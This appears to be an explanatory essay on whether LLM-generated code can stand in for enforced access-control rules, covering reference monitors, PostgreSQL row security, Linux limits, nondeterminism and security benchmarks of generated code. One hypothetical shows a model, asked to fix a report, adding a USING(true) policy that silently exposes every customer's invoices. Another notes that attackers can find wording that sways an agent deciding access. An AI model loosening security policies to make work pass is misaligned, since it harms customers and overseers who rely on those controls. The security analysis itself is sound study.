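# Can a model's generated code replace an enforced architecture?

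## What is the difference between generated code and an enforced rule?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next fragment and sampling one. Source code is text, so models can generate programs the same way, and many programmers now use them to do so. Most software that serves more than one person must also follow rules about who may do what and how much of the machine each job may use. Since the 1970s, the standard advice in computer security has been to put such rules in a small separate component that checks each action while the system runs. An enforced architecture follows that advice: someone states the rules explicitly, and the component applies them whatever the rest of the code does. Now that a model can write a permission check in seconds, is the separate component still needed?

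### One service, two rules

Take a small web service that stores invoices. Customers log in, look at their invoices, and now and then export them to a file. Two statements should hold the whole time:

- Users read only their own invoices.
- Each export job uses at most 512 MB of memory and 30 seconds.

An invariant is a statement that must hold at every moment a system runs. If the invariant is that no user can see another user's invoices, a service that shows Alice one of Bob's invoices even once a year breaks it. If a model writes that service, the resulting program is an artefact, the fixed thing that remains when a generating process has finished. A configuration or a policy file would also be an artefact.

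The easiest way to apply the two rules is to type them into the model's prompt. This makes the program more likely to contain the right checks but doesn't guarantee them. If the model leaves out the ownership check, the finished program shows Alice any invoice whose number she types in, even though the prompt contained the rule. If the code breaks the second rule, say by loading the entire invoice table into memory before filtering it, the machine runs out of memory. Training a rule into the model is a stronger version of the same approach. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model trained "never to do X" offers only a statistical assurance, which holds with some probability that depends on the input and the context.

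The next place is the generated program itself:

```python
def get_invoice(user, invoice_id):
    invoice = db.find_invoice(invoice_id)
    if invoice.customer != user.name:
        raise PermissionError
    return invoice
```

This check does protect invoices, because the comparison runs on every call to `get_invoice` and applies the same test every time. But it covers only `get_invoice`, so a `search_invoices` function that the model writes next week needs its own check. And if the model omits the two lines in the middle, the function still works for customers who open their own invoices. It also returns other customers' invoices, without crashing or logging an error. This is a silent violation, a forbidden action that succeeds without leaving any sign in the record of the run. Saltzer and Schroeder explained in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that people miss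 such mistakes because normal use rarely includes attempts at improper access, so an unwanted path can stay open unnoticed.

The resource rule is harder to write as code. An export function can check the elapsed time after each invoice and stop at 30 seconds, and it can estimate its own memory use. But these checks run only when execution reaches them, so they can't interrupt a single library call that builds a 2 GB document or a loop that never ends. Without the checks, the job is limited only by the machine.

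The last place is underneath the program. In PostgreSQL, an open-source database, the invoice rule takes two statements:

```sql
ALTER TABLE invoices ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_invoices ON invoices
    USING (customer = current_user);
```

According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, the database evaluates the expression in brackets for each row before it applies the query's own conditions, except for functions guaranteed to leak nothing. It leaves out rows that fail the test. If the generated code omits the ownership check and selects every invoice in the table, Alice gets only her own invoices. If the code selects Bob's invoices by name, she gets an empty result. The same expression also governs writes, so trying to insert an invoice under Bob's name causes an error.

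The example assumes that each customer has a database account, since `current_user` is the account that runs the query. It also assumes that the service does not connect as a superuser or as the owner of the table, because superusers always bypass row security and table owners normally do.

The operating system can count a program's memory use. On Linux, an administrator puts the export job in a control group, a set of processes that the kernel accounts for together, and writes 512 MB into the group's `memory.max` file. When the group's use reaches the limit and the kernel cannot reduce it, the kernel invokes its out-of-memory killer inside the group. This is metering, which means counting a program's use of a resource from outside and stopping the program at a limit. The limit applies whether or not the export code contains a memory check. However, the Linux kernel's *Control Group v2* documentation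 warns that use may go over the limit temporarily, and describes the tracking as "not completely water-tight".

The 30-second limit could mean processor time or time on the clock. The usual mechanism, described in the Linux man-pages' *getrlimit(2)*, limits processor time. At the soft limit, the kernel sends the process a signal that the program can catch and then keep running; at the hard limit, the kernel kills the process. Code without special privileges can lower its own hard limit but never raise it, so a program can't override the rule. But a job waiting for a slow network uses almost no processor time and could hang for an hour. The limit also applies per process, so a job that splits into four processes gets four allowances. If the people who wrote "30 seconds" meant time on the clock, they also need a timer outside the job. Such a difference between a formal rule and what its writers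 meant is a specification gap, and enforcing the rule as written doesn't close it.

An enforced rule protects only the invariant and does not repair the program running above it. A job that the kernel kills delivers no export. A report that adds up "all invoices" under row security may print a total that is too low, with no warning. PostgreSQL's manual gives a more serious example, a backup that silently omits some rows. To prevent this, the database has a setting that raises an error whenever a policy would filter the result.

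### What a reference monitor has to be

The function's ownership check, `invoice.customer != user.name`, is almost the same expression as the database's, `customer = current_user`. So the difference is where the comparison runs and what can bypass it.

The standard account of this difference comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. It dealt with computers shared by people with different security clearances, any of whom could write and run programs. The threat was a malicious user with a valid account. Since that user could run any code, Anderson placed the defence in whatever controls the execution of programs, without assuming that the programs were safe. The argument carries over easily to code from a language model because it doesn't depend on who wrote the program.

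Anderson's central concept is the reference monitor, a component that checks every security-relevant action against a policy before the action happens. A policy is an explicit, machine-readable set of rules about which actions the system allows. Anderson's report describes the policy as a matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or program that acts), a column for each object (a file, program or device) and the permitted operations in the cells. For example, Alice's row would have "read" in the column for her own invoices and nothing in the column for Bob's.

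A mechanism that implements the concept has to meet three requirements:

1. It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the mechanism, its checks are worth nothing.
2. It must always be invoked. If the designers suspend it for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must be tamper-proof and verifiable themselves.
3. It must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", and the analysis must be complete. Otherwise nobody can know that the checks work in every case.

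The report applied these requirements to the GCOS III operating system on a Honeywell machine. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, much as a reference monitor would. But programs called the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that memory check suspended, so the mechanism was not always invoked. The operating system itself also failed as a monitor, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several penetration exercises had shown that it was not tamper-proof.

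The check inside `get_invoice` fails in much the same way. It runs only when other code calls that function, and the next version of the program may drop it. Someone has to read the whole service to be sure that nothing reads the table by another route. These problems don't rule out enforcement in application code. Anderson allowed that a query system could contain its own reference monitor if it checked every reference to the data and users could not do general programming on the machine. An invoice service comes close to that if all data access passes through one short module, which a model could write, and the database is closed to everything else.

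Saltzer and Schroeder, working three years after Anderson, turned experience of this kind into eight design principles. They called one of them, complete mediation, the primary underpinning. It requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. The system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, since a check on `current_user` is useless if the service can be wrong about who is asking. Designers should also distrust any scheme that saves time by reusing the results of earlier checks. PostgreSQL's manual shows how outdated information can expose data. If a policy looks up a user's privilege level in a second table, and an administrator lowers that level while the user's query is waiting on a locked row, the policy can test the old level and show the user the new contents of the row.

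Fail-safe defaults is the principle of basing access decisions on permission, never on exclusion. A mistake in a mechanism that grants access tends to refuse something legitimate, and somebody complains, while a mistake in one that excludes tends to let something through and may go unnoticed. Engineers call the first "failing closed" and the second "failing open". PostgreSQL partly follows the principle. A table with row security on and no policy shows no rows, but if row security is off, anyone with ordinary access to the table can read all of it.

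Economy of mechanism means keeping the design simple enough to inspect line by line, which is the same as Anderson's size requirement. Least privilege gives each program only the permissions its job requires, so the export job has no right to delete invoices. Separation of privilege requires two separately held keys where a single key would be a single point of failure. Psychological acceptability matters to anyone who writes policies, because people who must translate what they want into a very different specification language will make errors. The remaining two principles are open design, which means that protection should not depend on keeping the mechanism secret, and least common mechanism, which means that users should share as little machinery as possible.

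Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight of their design principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, counted least privilege among the staples of the field but listed simplicity and complete mediation among the principles that "have failed to thrive".

Designs can be compared by their trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. A guarantee is a claim that holds for every run within stated assumptions. When the database enforces the rule, the base for the first invariant includes PostgreSQL, the operating system, the hardware, the text of the policy and the login code that identifies Alice. The generated query is outside the base, so the invariant holds even if the query is wrong. If the check moves into the program, every function that accesses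 the invoice table becomes part of the base.

### Three jobs for the model

Whether generated code can replace enforcement depends on what the model is doing, and the question runs three different jobs together.

In the first case, the model writes the program that contains the check, as with `get_invoice`. By the time Alice logs in, the model has finished and only the program runs. People can read the program, test it or try to prove things about it. Whether the check is correct or missing, it stays that way on every request until someone changes the code. The open questions are how often such programs contain the checks they need and how anyone would find out.

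In the second job the model itself decides each request. It usually works as an agent, a language model that acts on other systems by issuing tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to run a named operation with given arguments, such as `read_invoice(invoice_id=1042)`. Suppose a support agent can call `read_invoice` on any invoice but is instructed to show customers only their own. There is no finished check to inspect, because the model samples each decision afresh, and text inside an invoice can influence the result. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that acts as a reference monitor and correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time. In a thousand forbidden attempts, it would make about ten false permits, requests that the policy forbids and the system allows. An attacker who can search for wording that works may succeed more often than that. The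 alternative is a gate between the agent and the tool, a deterministic check that allows or rejects each proposed call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for this kind of enforcement and treats the model as an untrusted component.

The third job is to write the policy, or the component that enforces it. At run time, the system strictly enforces whatever the model wrote, including any mistakes. PostgreSQL combines ordinary policies with OR, so a row is visible if any one of them admits it. Suppose a model, asked to fix a report that shows too few invoices, adds a second policy for reading with the condition `USING (true)`. Every user with access to the table can then read every invoice, even though the original policy is still there and looks correct. But a policy is only a few lines long, so a person can review it far more easily than a whole service.

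Using models to write the rules is also practical because the right policy for an agent changes with the task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, saying that the work is done. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and have no other access to GitLab or to the user's browser session. Nobody can write that policy before the user makes the request, and a follow-up request to summarise the issue needs a different policy. Something has to derive each policy from the request, and a language model is the obvious candidate.

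A single product may well use models in all three ways. A coding assistant writes `get_invoice` and the script that sets up the row policy, and a support agent answers customers. If the agent connects to the database through Alice's account while talking to her, and the policy is right, it cannot show her Bob's invoices even if the model makes a bad decision. If it connects through the account that owns the table, row security normally does not apply, and the first invariant depends on the model's judgement.

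## Does it matter that the code came from a random process?

Random sampling doesn't prevent guarantees about a saved program, because the sampling is over before the program runs. If a programmer who has never used a model typed exactly the same `get_invoice`, anything a reviewer could prove or test about one copy would also hold for the other. A common argument against generated code is therefore wrong about saved programs. The argument is that nobody can guarantee anything about the result, because the model samples each fragment and a second run might have produced a different program.

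Some programs behave differently from run to run, for instance because two threads race to update the same row, but that has nothing to do with who wrote them. The exception is when a model decides each request itself, because it samples again for each one.

Sampling does take away a reason to trust the program before anyone has checked it. People have such a reason to trust compiler output, which no human wrote either, and much of the dispute over generated code is about whether a model resembles a compiler.

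### Models and compilers

A compiler translates source code in a language such as C into machine instructions, which almost nobody reads. Some developers expect that people who write prompts will stop reading C and Python, just as programmers stopped reading assembly when C arrived. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (December 2025), an essay from a software security company, argues that this comparison leaves out semantic preservation. A compiler may rearrange a program in many ways, but if the result doesn't do what the source code means, the compiler has a bug. A prompt has no such fixed meaning. A request to add error handling to a function could mean catching exceptions, validating the inputs, returning error codes or writing to a log, and a model may pick a different one each time.

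An exact input doesn't fully solve this. Trail of Bits asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate a small C function into Python:

```c
int increment(int n) {
    return n + 1;
}
```

All three models gave the same answer:

```python
def increment(n: int) -> int:
    return n + 1
```

The two functions differ at the largest number a C `int` can hold, usually 2,147,483,647. Python's integers have no upper limit, so the Python version returns 2,147,483,648. In C the addition overflows, which is undefined behaviour, so the number may wrap around to a negative one or the program may crash. None of the models' responses included this point.

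This is a good example of lost meaning, but an odd choice for an argument about randomness, since three different models agreed. The translation may not be wrong, either. Undefined behaviour permits any result, including the larger number, so the Python version is faulty only if another part of the original system relied on what happened at the overflow. Trail of Bits concedes that nobody can tell this from the function alone. A human translator would have to ask, and a model with no randomness would lack the same information.

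Compilers are similarly limited because they preserve only what the language can express. Cryptographic code often has to take the same time for every input, because otherwise an attacker can work out secrets from the timing. Most languages give programmers no way to state that requirement, and until recently there was no good way to make a compiler preserve it. If `get_invoice` lacks its ownership check, the compiled function will lack it too.

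A deterministic tool always gives the same output for the same input, but that output can still be wrong. For example, the tool could leave out the ownership check every time. The essay presents determinism as the big difference between compilers and models, but the argument depends mostly on correctness, meaning whether the output does what it should.

Conversely, a random generator can be part of a trustworthy process if something reliable rejects its bad outputs. *Djinnlang* (2026) describes a programming language with a model inside its compiler. The model receives a specification and some empty functions and fills them in with code and proofs, which other parts of the compiler verify. The code can differ each time, and people almost never need to read it. But this works only because a specification in that language, unlike one in English, fully determines what the program means. *The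 New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of attempts to combine models with compilers, describes semantic correctness as harder to ensure than correct syntax.

### Unreliable parts and unreliable people

In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Haldar thinks the objection misses the point because engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts. Threads run in an unpredictable order, garbage collectors (which free unused memory) start at unpredictable moments, caches hit or miss depending on earlier use, and external libraries change when their maintainers update them. Programmers cope with all of this, and Haldar wants them to treat models the same way, with detailed specifications, tests and feedback.

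The general point seems right, but the examples are less like code generation than they look. A cache miss normally makes a program slower without changing its answer. Threads can change the answer, which is why programmers add locks. A library update is probably the closest match, since it can silently change what a program does. In each case, something has to make the result acceptable despite the variation. For generated code, Haldar relies on running the program and comparing its behavior with what its author intended. This works well for an export that crashes but badly for a missing permission check, which causes no crash or error in normal use.

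Programmers make mistakes too, and nobody concludes from this that handwritten code can never carry a guarantee. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,223 C++ programs from three models with 1,695 human solutions to the same 851 competition tasks. Sanitizers, tools that check a running program for memory errors and overflows, found violations in 9.3% of the generated programs that compiled and 2.6% of the human ones. After adjustment for code length and test results, the odds of a violation were about twice as high for generated code. Signed integer overflow, the problem in the `increment` example, was about eight times as common in generated code, while reads beyond the end of an array were more common in human code.

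A second tool reversed the ranking. Among the programs it could decide, this bounded model checker, which examines every path through a program up to a fixed number of loop repetitions, was more likely to flag the human-written ones. The three models were fairly small ones that anyone can download, and Mahmud and colleagues make no claim about the best current models. Competition programs also have no users or permissions. The study can't settle whether people or models write better permission checks, but it does show that both write flawed code.

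Chacón Sartori (2025) argues in *Architectures of Error* that people and models write faulty code for different reasons. People get tired, misremember, misunderstand or occasionally write malicious code, while models reproduce patterns from their training data, including insecure ones. He concludes that the reliability of a model's code always depends on external validation. Trail of Bits wants models to be less likely than humans to make errors, but judged in December 2025 that they were "not even close". A lower error rate would be a reason to prefer a model as the author, but it wouldn't show that this particular `get_invoice` contains its check.

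### Switching the randomness off

Developers might try to avoid the problem by making the model deterministic, usually by lowering a setting called temperature. At each step the model gives every possible next fragment a score. The software divides the scores by the temperature, raises *e* to each result, and scales the values into probabilities that add up to 1. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a support agent with four possible actions, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, the agent picks the top action with probability 64%. At 0.5 this rises to 87%. At zero the division is impossible, so the software usually takes the fragment with the highest score.

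In principle, the same prompt should then always give the same text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens (text fragments). From the next token, 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

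The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The result for one user therefore depends on how busy the server is. The difference is usually tiny, but if two fragments have almost equal scores, it can change which one scores higher, and everything generated after that point may change.

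In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, and measured how test scores varied. The standard deviation of one model's accuracy was about 9 percentage points on a set of mathematics problems and 1.7 points on easy programming problems. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones reduced these to zero and 0.4 points.

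Engineers can fix this. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fix raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem". Still, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that the same prompt can produce different text at temperature zero, including in code generation. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 ignore the temperature setting altogether.

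Even with perfect reproducibility, if the highest-scoring version of `get_invoice` has no ownership check, the model would omit the check every time. Reproducibility would also hold only for that exact prompt. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) found, across three models and five programming languages, that changing a single character of the prompt can turn secure code into vulnerable code. Reproducible generation is useful for investigating how a fault arose, but a team that only wants the same program again can save the file.

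### Generating the program again

Saving the generated file is not enough once the program has to change. Suppose a team has reviewed `get_invoice` and tested it by trying to open Bob's invoices from Alice's account. Their findings apply only to that version of the code. If a programmer then edits three lines, a reviewer can concentrate on those lines and what depends on them. But if a model rewrites the whole module, the new version may share few lines with the old one, and the team has to confirm again that every check is there.

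Some developers want to routinely replace programs with newly generated ones instead of maintaining the old code. Treude (2026), in *Disposable Implementations*, calls this regeneration. He gives the example of a service with a retry safeguard that someone added after a failure. Nobody documented it or wrote a test for it. The agents that regenerate the service leave the safeguard out because they receive no information about it, and the new version passes every test. A permission check added after a complaint could disappear in the same way.

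The best argument for regenerating code is that its specification can contain everything important. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) takes this view and recommends that reviewers audit the specification rather than the code, but warns that any error in the specification will spread to every version. Di Santi (2026), in *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, provides some evidence that this approach can work for permission rules. He had a model generate ten authorization engines from one fixed specification, without showing it any earlier version. The specification contained a table of rules and required each engine to refuse anything the rules didn't mention and to let a refusal override a permission. All ten engines passed a comparison with a separately written reference program on selected difficult cases and 1,000 random requests.

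That is an encouraging result for a small and unusually precise specification, but Di Santi says it doesn't prove the engines correct. Even if one generated engine in five were faulty, ten in a row would still be good about 11% of the time. And about nine times out of ten, a test of 1,000 random requests would miss a fault that affects one request in 10,000.

Treude describes a smaller experiment by Bartz-Beielstein, who deleted a 239-line module and had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild it three times. Every version passed all 37 evaluations. The records that made this possible were 805 lines long, more than three times the length of the module, and somebody now has to maintain them instead. *Software Supply Chains are Dead* (2026), which studies replacing external libraries with regenerated code, cautions that passing the existing tests doesn't show that untested edge cases are safe. *The Spec Growth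 Engine* (2026) cites software engineer Böckeler's observation that the output still varies even when the specification is precise.

The database's row policy avoids most of this. A team could regenerate the invoice service every night without touching the policy, and what they know about the policy would remain valid. They would have to recheck the policy only if they also regenerated something it depends on, such as the login code that identifies Alice.

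### Two hundred endpoints

A model would have to omit permission checks very rarely before nobody needed to review its code. Suppose the invoice service grows to 200 endpoints (addresses at which it accepts requests), and each needs its own permission check. If each endpoint has its check with probability 0.99, and the endpoints are independent, the probability that all 200 have it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. At 0.999 it is about 82%. For a 99% chance that no check is missing, the model could omit only about one in 20,000. These rates are illustrative, and the next section gives measured ones.

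Independence is a strong assumption. It means that a missing check on one endpoint tells you nothing about the others. Without it, the same rates allow a wide range of results:

| Chance that an endpoint has its check | Average number missing | All 200 present, if independent | All 200 present, full possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2 | 13% | 0% to 99% |
| 0.999 | 0.2 | 82% | 80% to 99.9% |
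| 0.99995 | 0.01 | 99% | 99% to 99.995% |

At the top of each range, the errors all occur together. In the first row, this means 99 services out of 100 are perfect and the other one has no checks at all. At the bottom of the first range, the model leaves out exactly two checks in every service, in a different place each time.

Real errors tend to occur together. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models identical prompts for small automation tools and found largely the same weaknesses in all three models' code. For example, every script that watched a folder could be made to use files outside it. So 13% is probably too low an estimate of how often a service is complete. But the average number of missing checks is still two, so the incomplete services must be missing more checks on average. A second model may also repeat the first one's mistake, so it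 is a weaker safeguard than an independent second author would be.

If the model decides each request itself with an error rate of 0.1%, a million decisions produce 1,000 errors on average, whether or not the errors are independent. Some of those errors would be refusals of legitimate requests, and the rest would be approvals of requests that should have been refused. A missing check in a saved program can do more damage because it affects every request to that endpoint, but once someone finds it, they can fix it by adding the two lines. When a model makes a wrong decision once in a thousand requests, there is no corresponding line to correct.

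All these figures are averages, so they don't account for someone deliberately looking for the fault. If one endpoint of 200 lacks its check, 99.5% of the endpoints are safe, but an attacker can try all of them in a few minutes. The attacker may not even need to try them all. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) points out that a model repeats the same patterns across the applications it writes, so an application's visible behavior can hint at its hidden weaknesses.

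The same applies to decisions at run time. If each forbidden request had an independent 0.1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 1,000 of them would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The errors may instead be concentrated in certain requests. A model could be right on 999,000 ordinary requests and wrong on 1,000 that share a peculiar wording. Its measured error rate would be 0.1%, but it would be wrong every time an attacker used that wording.

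## How often does generated code contain the permission checks it needs?

Suppose the team behind the invoice service asks a model for a page that shows a single invoice. The model returns this handler, the function that answers requests to one address:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
def show_invoice(invoice_id):
    invoice = db.find_invoice(invoice_id)
    if invoice is None:
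        abort(404)
    return render(invoice)
```

The code comes with three tests, and all of them pass. In the first, Alice logs in and opens invoice 1042, which is hers. In the second, she requests an invoice that doesn't exist and gets a "not found" error. In the third, a visitor who hasn't logged in sees the login page. But Bob can open invoice 1042 too, because `@login_required` admits every logged-in customer and no line compares the invoice's owner with the person requesting it. A fourth test, in which Bob requests Alice's invoice, would expose the flaw, but someone would have to think of writing it.

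Authorization means deciding whether a particular user may perform a particular action on a particular object, but a login check only establishes who the user is. In *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) define an access-control flaw as a case where the code allows at least one request that should be denied, which is a false permit. Functional tests mostly catch the opposite mistake, in which the code denies a legitimate request.

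P is also different in every application. Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, use almost the same invoice handler to contrast access control with SQL injection, in which text from a user alters a database query. Injection is a mistake in any application, so scanner makers can write one rule for it per language. The same invoice handler would be correct in an application where invoices are shared. Where invoices are private, it is faulty only if nothing else in the system keeps Bob away from Alice's rows. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, observes that fixes for memory errors and cross-site scripting usually stay within one function. The fix for `show_invoice` is also short, but a reviewer can't tell from the function alone that it needs one.

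### Working code and secure code

Several research groups now test both whether generated code works and whether it withstands attacks. They count a program as secure only if it also works, since a program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities.

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built SusVibes, the most realistic of these tests, from 186 real security flaws. They searched the history of open-source Python projects for changes that had fixed such a flaw. For each one, they went back to the version before the fix, deleted the flawed feature and asked a coding agent to rewrite it from a description that didn't mention the flaw. The agent's code then had to pass the project's functional tests and, separately, security tests based on those that came with the original fix. The projects average 236,000 lines, so the agent also had to work within a large program.

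Endor Labs, a software security company, runs an extended version as a public leaderboard. It has 200 tasks from 108 projects, covering 77 types of weakness (Endor Labs, *AI Code Security Benchmark*). The most recent results, both from September, are in Compagna's *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026). The table compares them with a now outdated result from the original study. Its last column is the second score divided by the first.

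| Model and coding agent | Results from | Code works | Code works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-agent | December 2025 | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | September 2026 | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | September 2026 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

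In the original study, about four in five working solutions from Claude 4 Sonnet were insecure, compared with a little under three in five for the best current systems. That is a large improvement, though the comparison is rough because the top row comes from a slightly different set of tasks. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 have almost the same figure in the last column, which suggests that Fable 5.1 leads mainly because more of its code works.

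The original fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Endor Labs has a model examine suspicious runs and removes solutions that it judges to be recalled or looked up. The ranking depends on these removals. With those solutions left in, Opus 5 would score 46.4% on security and Fable 5.1 would score 41.3%. Each system also attempts each task only once, and Endor Labs sells security products, so differences of a few points don't mean much.

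These scores don't give the failure rate of an ordinary endpoint, because SusVibes contains only features that a human developer got wrong at first. The original human code would score zero for security. Less selective tests give lower failure rates. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an older study that found exploitable flaws in at least 11% of 2,500 PHP websites written by GPT-4. Even that is far above the rate of one omission in 20,000 that a service with 200 endpoints would need for a 99% chance of having every check.

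When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness to watch for in each task, its share of secure solutions rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, while its share of working solutions fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. When the agent had to predict the relevant weaknesses itself, it listed about seven types per task and still often missed the right one.

A more favorable result comes from *BaxBench* (2025), a set of 392 tasks in which a model writes a complete backend, the server side of a web application. The benchmark's original test of 11 models in early 2025 found that even the leading ones rarely wrote backends that were both correct and secure. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reproduces published BaxBench results that compare different prompts. When the prompt didn't mention security, 86% of the backends worked, and 56% both worked and withstood the benchmark's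 attacks. When it gave specific instructions against every vulnerability in the scenario, those figures were 81% and 69%. The instructions helped considerably, but about 15% of the working backends still had a flaw that the prompt had warned against. *BaxBench* calls this prompt "unrealistic" because a developer would have to anticipate every vulnerability to write it.

### Most of the evidence is about other flaws

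Much of the research on generated code measures injection, memory errors and weak cryptography, which are easier to test for than missing permission checks because they are mistakes in any application. Santos de Moura and colleagues had 32 models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, write 380,800 programs for 119 small tasks in five languages. In every model family, the newest version wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest, but no family closed the gap between working code and secure code. Most models still failed to prevent log injection, which lets an attacker forge log entries. The newest proprietary models also made some memory and integer errors that their predecessors had avoided. Each task is a single function, so there is little opportunity to test whether the code checks who owns a record, such as an invoice.

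Veracode, another company that sells security testing, reports an average security pass rate of 56% over more than 100 models and four years, and says that the rate hasn't changed (*2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, 2026). That average includes so many old models that it would move slowly even if new ones were much better. But of the 11 models added this year, six scored only 50–53%, and the best, GPT-5.5, reached 68%, so the stagnation looks real on these 80 tasks. The tasks cover just four categories of vulnerability, and scores can differ greatly between them. On cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs in another user's browser, the pass rate was 15%, according to Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026). A model could improve greatly in any of these categories without writing more ownership checks.

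There is little data on authorization itself. Zhao and colleagues break down their access-control tasks by type of application and report the share of working solutions that were secure. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 33.3% on developer tools and zero on data science, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero on developer tools and 16.7% on data science. Simple fractions like one third and one sixth probably come from a handful of tasks each, so they can't establish a rate or show which model is better.

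In the master's thesis *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*, Khan (2026) tested backends closer to the invoice service. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote code for five jobs, including role-based permissions and file sharing. Khan ran automatic scanners on the backends and then attacked them by hand. The scanners that read the source code mostly reported configuration problems. The manual attacks found deeper flaws, such as mass assignment, where a user changes a field that the application should have protected. DeepSeek's code usually built without errors, yet it was the most vulnerable of the three and included broken object-level authorization, the same flaw as in `show_invoice`. Gemini's code had the most syntax errors but tended to be safer. Three models and five jobs are too few for a ranking, but the results show that a clean build or a clean scan doesn't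 mean the code has the permission checks it needs.

One task on the Endor Labs leaderboard shows how such a flaw can arise from code that looks harmless. Home Assistant, a home-automation program, has a login check that covers its ordinary pages. Its developers had once published the error log as a static file, which the web server delivers without that check, so anyone on the network could read it. Fable 5.1 was the only model on the leaderboard to write this feature securely. Before editing anything, the agent read the code that serves static files and recognized that they bypass the check. It then made the log an ordinary page. The missing login check, like a missing ownership check, could not be seen in the lines that published the log.

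### Can a model find and repair the missing check?

If models often leave checks out, another model might be able to find the missing ones. Duarte and colleagues tested this on 30 published access-control flaws in 25 open-source applications. The applications had a median of 220 routes (combinations of an address and a request type), and the largest had 999. An agent that simply searched the code for such flaws found three of the 30. CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used scanners, found none.

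The researchers then had the same model follow a procedure called ABSENTIA. Agents first work out how the application declares its routes and record each one in a graph, along with the code that serves it and any checks that run before that code. For each route, an agent then writes down what the route should guarantee, such as that only an invoice's owner can read it, and tries to construct a request that would violate that guarantee. The model found 19 of the 30 flaws this way, or 17 excluding the two it also reported in the repaired version. A second model checking all the reports confirmed only 51% of them, which leaves a human reviewer with many doubtful ones.

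Most of the improvement came from going through the routes one by one, probably because an agent that chooses what to read as it goes has no record of what it skipped. But 11 flaws remained, and a team that runs the tool on its own service doesn't know how many flaws the tool has missed.

Some flaws survive a careful reading because the code contains a check that does nothing. According to *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a check must apply to the logged-in user and to the object that the request touches, end the request on failure, and be strong enough for the operation, so that permission to read doesn't allow deletion. The paper reports a violation in a business-intelligence platform's code for deleting access tokens, the credentials that scripts use to log in. Before deleting a token, the code calls a permission library to check whether the user may delete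 it. But the code fills in the token's owner from the current user's account instead of looking it up in the database, so the library always treats the token as the user's own and approves the deletion. Any logged-in user who knows the identifier of someone else's token can delete it.

Yang and colleagues asked a model to find authorization flaws in this code, and it reported none. When they asked whether anything restricted the deletion, it cited the useless check. In their own system, FLINT, the model can flag any data access as needing protection, but only a conventional program that traces where each value comes from can declare the access safe. On 69 pairs of vulnerable and repaired endpoints, FLINT reported 85.2% of the vulnerable ones, compared with 46.7% for the same model alone.

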